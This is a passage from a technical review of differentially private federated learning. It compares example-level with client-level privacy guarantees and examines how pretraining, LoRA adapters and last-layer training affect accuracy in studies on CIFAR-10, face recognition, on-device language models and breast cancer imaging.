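| Last layer of ResNet-18 | 5,130 | 0.9S | 0.17 |
| All of ViT-Base | 86 million | 116S | 22 |
| Rank-16 adapters in ViT-Base | 590,000 | 9.6S | 1.8 |
| Last layer of ViT-Base | 7,690 | 1.1S | 0.21 |

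A last layer can only recombine the frozen features, so it fails if they don't separate the classes. Adapters can change the features, but the parameter count understates their problem with noise. If the noise on the two matrices is E_B and E_A, the model receives

(B + E_B)(A + E_A) = BA + B·E_A + E_B·A + E_B·E_A.

Each noise term is multiplied by a matrix, and the last term is noise times noise. Fixing A at its starting value leaves only BA + E_B·A, but then the correction can only combine the 16 rows that A started with. *Differentially Private Federated Low Rank Adaptation Beyond Fixed-Matrix* (2025) describes this as a dilemma between amplified noise and too little capacity to learn. *Rethinking LoRA for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning in Large Models* (2026) finds that plain LoRA loses accuracy in private federated training, especially in large vision models.

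Pretraining helps even if clients then train every parameter, because it shortens the distance still to go, f₀ − f*, in the convergence bound discussed earlier. With that distance written out, the bound's best rate is proportional to

√((f₀ − f*) × d) / (Kε).

If a pretrained start removes three quarters of that distance, the bound halves, as it would with twice as many clients.

### Results that protect one image instead of one client

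*DP-FedAdamW* reports 90.68% accuracy on strongly non-IID CIFAR-10 data with Swin-Base, a large vision transformer. The model started from weights pretrained on ImageNet-22K, a very large public collection of labelled photographs, and clients trained only rank-16 adapters. The privacy guarantee protects individual images rather than whole clients. These differences make it misleading to compare this accuracy with the best client-level result for ResNet-18 trained from scratch, which is 20 points lower.

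Its 50 clients hold 1,000 images each on average, and five take part in each round. Each participating client takes 20 local steps. In each step it computes a gradient for each of 16 images, clips each gradient to a length of at most C, adds them up and adds noise with standard deviation C (a noise multiplier of 1). One image can change the sum by at most C, so the noise hides its effect well.

The same noise protects a whole client much less than it protects a single image. Over 20 steps of 16 images, a client can shift the total by up to 320C if its gradients all point the same way. The noise that five clients add over those steps has a standard deviation of √100 × C, or 10C. The shift can therefore be 32 times the standard deviation of the noise, which is equivalent to a client-level noise multiplier of about 0.03. The client-level experiments described earlier used values around 1. Group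 privacy leads to the same conclusion, since ε = 1 for one image becomes ε = 1,000 for a client with 1,000 images.

*DP-FedAdamW* uses two existing algorithm names for methods that work differently. Its "DP-FedAvg" baseline, which reached 88.23% in the same test, clips each image's gradient, whereas the algorithm that McMahan and colleagues gave that name clips a client's whole update. Its version of DP-FedSAM adds noise to both gradients in each step and uses about twice the privacy budget. Shi and colleagues' version adds noise once, to the finished update, so the extra gradient in each step uses no extra privacy budget. The ResNet-18 accuracies quoted from *DP-FedAdamW* in the previous section are also example-level results, and the paper's appendix describes LoRA fine-tuning in all experiments, so they are not evidence about client-level training from scratch.

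The language experiments show how much the two guarantees can differ. *DP-FedAdamW* fine-tuned RoBERTa-Base, a pretrained language model, to tell positive from negative film reviews, with four clients all taking part in 100 rounds. Its baseline scored 49%, no better than guessing, and its optimiser scored 91%. Hiding one of four clients over 100 rounds at ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵ would require a z of about 6. Each parameter of the average would then receive noise with a standard deviation of 1.5S, which is more than the maximum length of the whole average.

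*DP-FedSOFIM* (Nair, Sen and colleagues, 2026) also protects single records. It trains on features from a frozen ResNet-20, with 20 clients that all take part in every round. The server uses a running average of the noisy gradients to estimate the curvature of the loss, and rescales each step accordingly. This uses no extra privacy budget because it works only with gradients that are already private. At ε = 10 it improved on plain private gradient descent by up to 4.55% on CIFAR-10 and 5.16% on PathMNIST, a set of tissue images. If the 20 clients split CIFAR-10's training images equally, each holds 2,500 and can shift the sum of gradients by up to 2,500 times as much as one image can. The rescaling would also use no extra privacy budget if the sum were protected at the client level, but the experiments don't test this.

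Much of the recent work on federated fine-tuning of large language models also protects individual training examples. In *SDFLoRA* (2026), each client trains a shared adapter with added noise and clipping per example or per small batch, and a personal adapter that it trains without noise and does not share. In *Beyond Parameter Aggregation* (2026), clients share their models' answers to a set of public prompts instead of adapter weights. The answers have the same example-level privacy guarantee as the fine-tuning that produced the model.

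*DP-FedLoRA* (2025) is closer to client-level privacy. Each device fine-tunes a language model, clips its finished adapter matrices and adds Gaussian noise before sending them. This clipping limits the influence of all the data on the device. But each device adds the full amount of noise itself, as in local differential privacy, so the average is much noisier than if a trusted server added the noise.

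### A linear layer shared by 96 organisations

Rangwala, Sinnott and Buyya (2025), in *Topology-Aware Differential Privacy in Hierarchical Federated Learning*, do protect whole participants. They simulated 96 organisations, or silos, and clipped each silo's entire update. The silos trained only a linear layer on frozen features from a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. Compressing the 512 features to 32 and merging CIFAR-10's ten classes into two left 66 trainable parameters.

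After ten rounds at ε = 0.99 and δ = 10⁻⁵, accuracy was 82.9%, compared with 97.2% without privacy. On news articles sorted into two groups, with a frozen sentence encoder, accuracy was 75.8% with privacy and 93.8% without. A convolutional network with about 500,000 parameters, trained from scratch by the same 96 silos, did no better than chance. The paper concludes that silo-level privacy is suited to fine-tuning pretrained models, because the number of trained parameters determines whether training is feasible.

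The contrast with training from scratch supports that conclusion, but the accuracies should be compared with guessing. The paper describes 82.9% as recovering 85% of the non-private accuracy. With two equally common classes, guessing gets 50%, so the private model kept about 70% of the improvement over guessing on images and about 59% on text.

The task is also very small. A last layer for all ten classes on all 512 features would have 78 times as many parameters, and the norm of the added noise would be almost nine times as large. Rangwala and colleagues tested a modest increase, from 66 to 258 parameters. Accuracy fell from 79.8% to 75.9% in one federation with unequal regions, and from 69.5% to 66.3% in a more unequal one. With only 96 participants, each added parameter lowers accuracy. The stated ε covers only the noisy updates, although the compression step also used the training images.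 Computing the compression from public images would avoid this uncounted use of the training data.

The result looks worse than it would with a trusted server because the silos report to regional aggregators, and the noise in each region must be enough to hide a silo from anyone who sees the regional sums. The 82.9% run had six equal regions, so the global sum had √6 (about 2.4) times the noise that a single trusted server would need to add.

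### Adapters on phones

*Training Large-Vocabulary Neural Language Models by Private Federated Learning for Resource-Constrained Devices* (Xu, Song and colleagues at Apple, 2022) tests adapters with a user-level privacy guarantee of ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁶. The model has a vocabulary of 100,000 words, each represented by 256 numbers, so the word vectors alone hold 25.6 million parameters, far more than in any of Google's keyboard models.

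They also tried a method that adds noise to fewer word vectors. In each round the server samples, say, 5,000 words. Each device trains the full model but sends back only the vectors of those words and the rest of the network. The server adds noise to what it receives and leaves all other word vectors unchanged. To keep the updates correct on average, devices scale up the change to each word's vector according to how rarely the server samples that word.

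The table gives perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. The model for Stack Overflow posts was trained from scratch. For voice assistant queries, training started from a model already trained on a smaller set of anonymised, labelled queries.

| Training | Stack Overflow, from scratch | Voice assistant, from a trained model |
|---|---|---|
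| Starting model | none | 71.8 |
| No privacy, on a server | 51.0 | 67.3 |
| Private, whole model | 66.5 | 67.2 |
| Private, 5,000 words per round | 64.8 | 67.1 |
| Private, LoRA with rank 64 | 80.1 | 67.6 |
| Private, 10,000 words per round and LoRA | 77.4 | 67.5 |

When training started from scratch, LoRA made the private model much worse, because W stays frozen at random values and a low-rank correction can't turn those into a useful network. When training started from a trained model, every private version matched the model trained without privacy. Sending fewer parameters didn't improve the result in that case, but combining word sampling with LoRA cut each device's upload from 112 to 4.8 megabytes.

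Private training of the whole model lowered the speech recognition error rate from the starting model's 4.29% to 4.09%, compared with 3.97% for training without privacy. The results on real phones were similar, at 4.12% and 4.13%. The ε of 2 assumes uniform sampling, so it describes the simulated runs better than the runs on phones.

### Face recognition with millions of users

In *Learning to Generate Image Embeddings with User-level Differential Privacy*, Xu, Collins and colleagues (2022) trained a much larger network at Google, a ResNet-50 with 23.8 million parameters. It turns a photograph of a face into 128 numbers that are similar for pictures of the same person. Each user held pictures of only one person, and the privacy guarantee covers all of a user's pictures.

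The usual way to train such a network is to add a last layer with one class per person. With 10 million people, that layer would have 1.28 billion parameters, all of which would need noise. DP-FedEmb avoids this by never sharing the last layer. The server puts users into random groups of 32, and each group trains its own temporary last layer along with the shared network. The server applies clipping and noise only to the change in the shared network. This works because the data are in a data centre, where the server can combine several people's pictures, so users have to trust the server with their pictures.

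On a set of synthetic faces with 9,047 users, the non-private network recognised 75.5% of matching pairs at a threshold that wrongly accepted one in 1,000 non-matching pairs. DP-FedEmb and DP-FedAvg both reached 72.4%. Their ε values, respectively 3.90 and 5.62 at δ = 10⁻⁷, are extrapolated to 10 million users with 131,000 per round. The actual training used 64 groups per round and z = 0.02, which gives almost no formal privacy. The extrapolation depends on the same assumption as the accuracy estimate for the Reddit model.

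They also ran the method with a real guarantee. With 98,960 users, 128 groups per round and z = 1.39, ε was 24.86 at δ = 10⁻⁵, using the stricter replace-one definition. DP-FedEmb recognised 19.8% of matching pairs and DP-FedAvg 13.4%. The noise in the average, relative to the clipping norm, was about 35 times as large as in the small experiment. Even with a pretrained start, nearly 100,000 users were not enough to train a network of this size to useful accuracy.

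ResNet-50 with the middle half of its blocks frozen, leaving 15.5 million parameters to train, did worse than the full network except under very heavy noise. Face recognition improved steadily with the number of trained parameters, perhaps because telling faces apart requires features that a network trained on ordinary objects lacks. MobileNetV2, with 2.4 million parameters, was more robust to noise than ResNet-50 but less accurate overall. The same small amount of noise lowered recognition from 68.9% to 67.6% for MobileNetV2 and from 79.1% to 72.6% for ResNet-50. This matches the earlier CIFAR-10 results for networks trained from scratch.

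### Twenty clients with medical images

The hospital case has few clients, and a recent experiment shows how badly private training can go there, even with pretrained models. Kankanamge, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Federated Vision-Language and Vision-Only Models for Privacy-Aware Breast Cancer Imaging*, divided thermal images of breasts among 20 simulated clients and fine-tuned several pretrained models. Most were versions of CLIP, which learns from images paired with text. Without privacy, the models distinguished sick from healthy patients with an AUC between 0.940 and 0.990. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

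Client-level noise lowered the AUC by 0.375, so even a model that started at 0.99 would fall to about 0.6. Kankanamge and colleagues attribute the loss to adding noise to the full model, including the text encoder, which clients did not train in most of the CLIP models. Adding noise to a frozen encoder was an avoidable mistake, because a parameter that no client changes contains no information about any client.

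But correcting it would probably not have been enough. The image encoder of CLIP ViT-B/16, which clients did train, has about 86 million parameters. With ten clients in a round and z = 1, the noise on these parameters alone is about 930 times as long as the longest possible update. Leaving out the text encoder, with roughly 63 million parameters, makes the noise only a quarter shorter than it would be if clients trained both encoders. Training just a last layer for two classes would reduce the noise to about three times the length of the longest possible update, which is still long for so few clients.

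The experiment is a poor test of medical usefulness. The year a picture was taken predicted the diagnosis with an AUC of 0.974, so the models may have learned differences between recording sessions instead of signs of disease. The client-level guarantee was also weaker for 27 of the 151 patients in the training set, because more than one client had copies of their pictures.

### Does public data flatter the result?

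Cats, ships and trucks are common in ImageNet as well as in CIFAR-10, so a network pretrained on ImageNet may already be able to tell CIFAR-10's classes apart. High private accuracy would then mostly measure what the network learned from public data. The 66-parameter layer that Rangwala and colleagues trained supports this objection. It reached 97.2% without noise, so the frozen features had nearly separated the two groups before the silos contributed anything. The problem is even clearer with Tiny-ImageNet, another benchmark in *DP-FedAdamW*, because it is a subset of ImageNet with smaller pictures. The data treated as private therefore come from the same collection as the public data.

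Pretraining can also help when the private task looks quite different from the public data. In face recognition experiments at Google, Xu and colleagues found that MobileNetV2 pretrained on ImageNet identified only 0.27% of matching pairs before any private training, so pretraining alone had not solved the task. Starting from those weights still raised its final result from 62.8% to 68.9% in training without noise, and by more than 5 points at equal noise levels. When they pretrained on photographs of landmarks instead, the result could be worse than with no pretraining.

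A gain of about 6 points on a dissimilar task is much smaller than the gap between pretrained and untrained models on CIFAR-10. The high CIFAR-10 accuracies are therefore weak evidence about tasks that have no similar public data, as is often the case for medical images. On a second set of breast images, Kankanamge and colleagues' models could not reliably separate benign from malignant cases even without privacy (AUC 0.504 to 0.637).

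Reporting the starting model's accuracy would show how much the private data added. The Apple results include the starting model's perplexity on the voice-assistant queries, which private training lowered from 71.8 to 67.2. That improvement can only have come from the users' data, although the starting model had learned from queries of the same kind.

Pretraining also narrows the guarantee, because the noise protects the clients who take part in fine-tuning but not the people whose pictures or words are in the pretraining data. Google's public images came from open web pages, and Apple's starting model was trained on real users' queries, which the company had anonymised but not protected with differential privacy.
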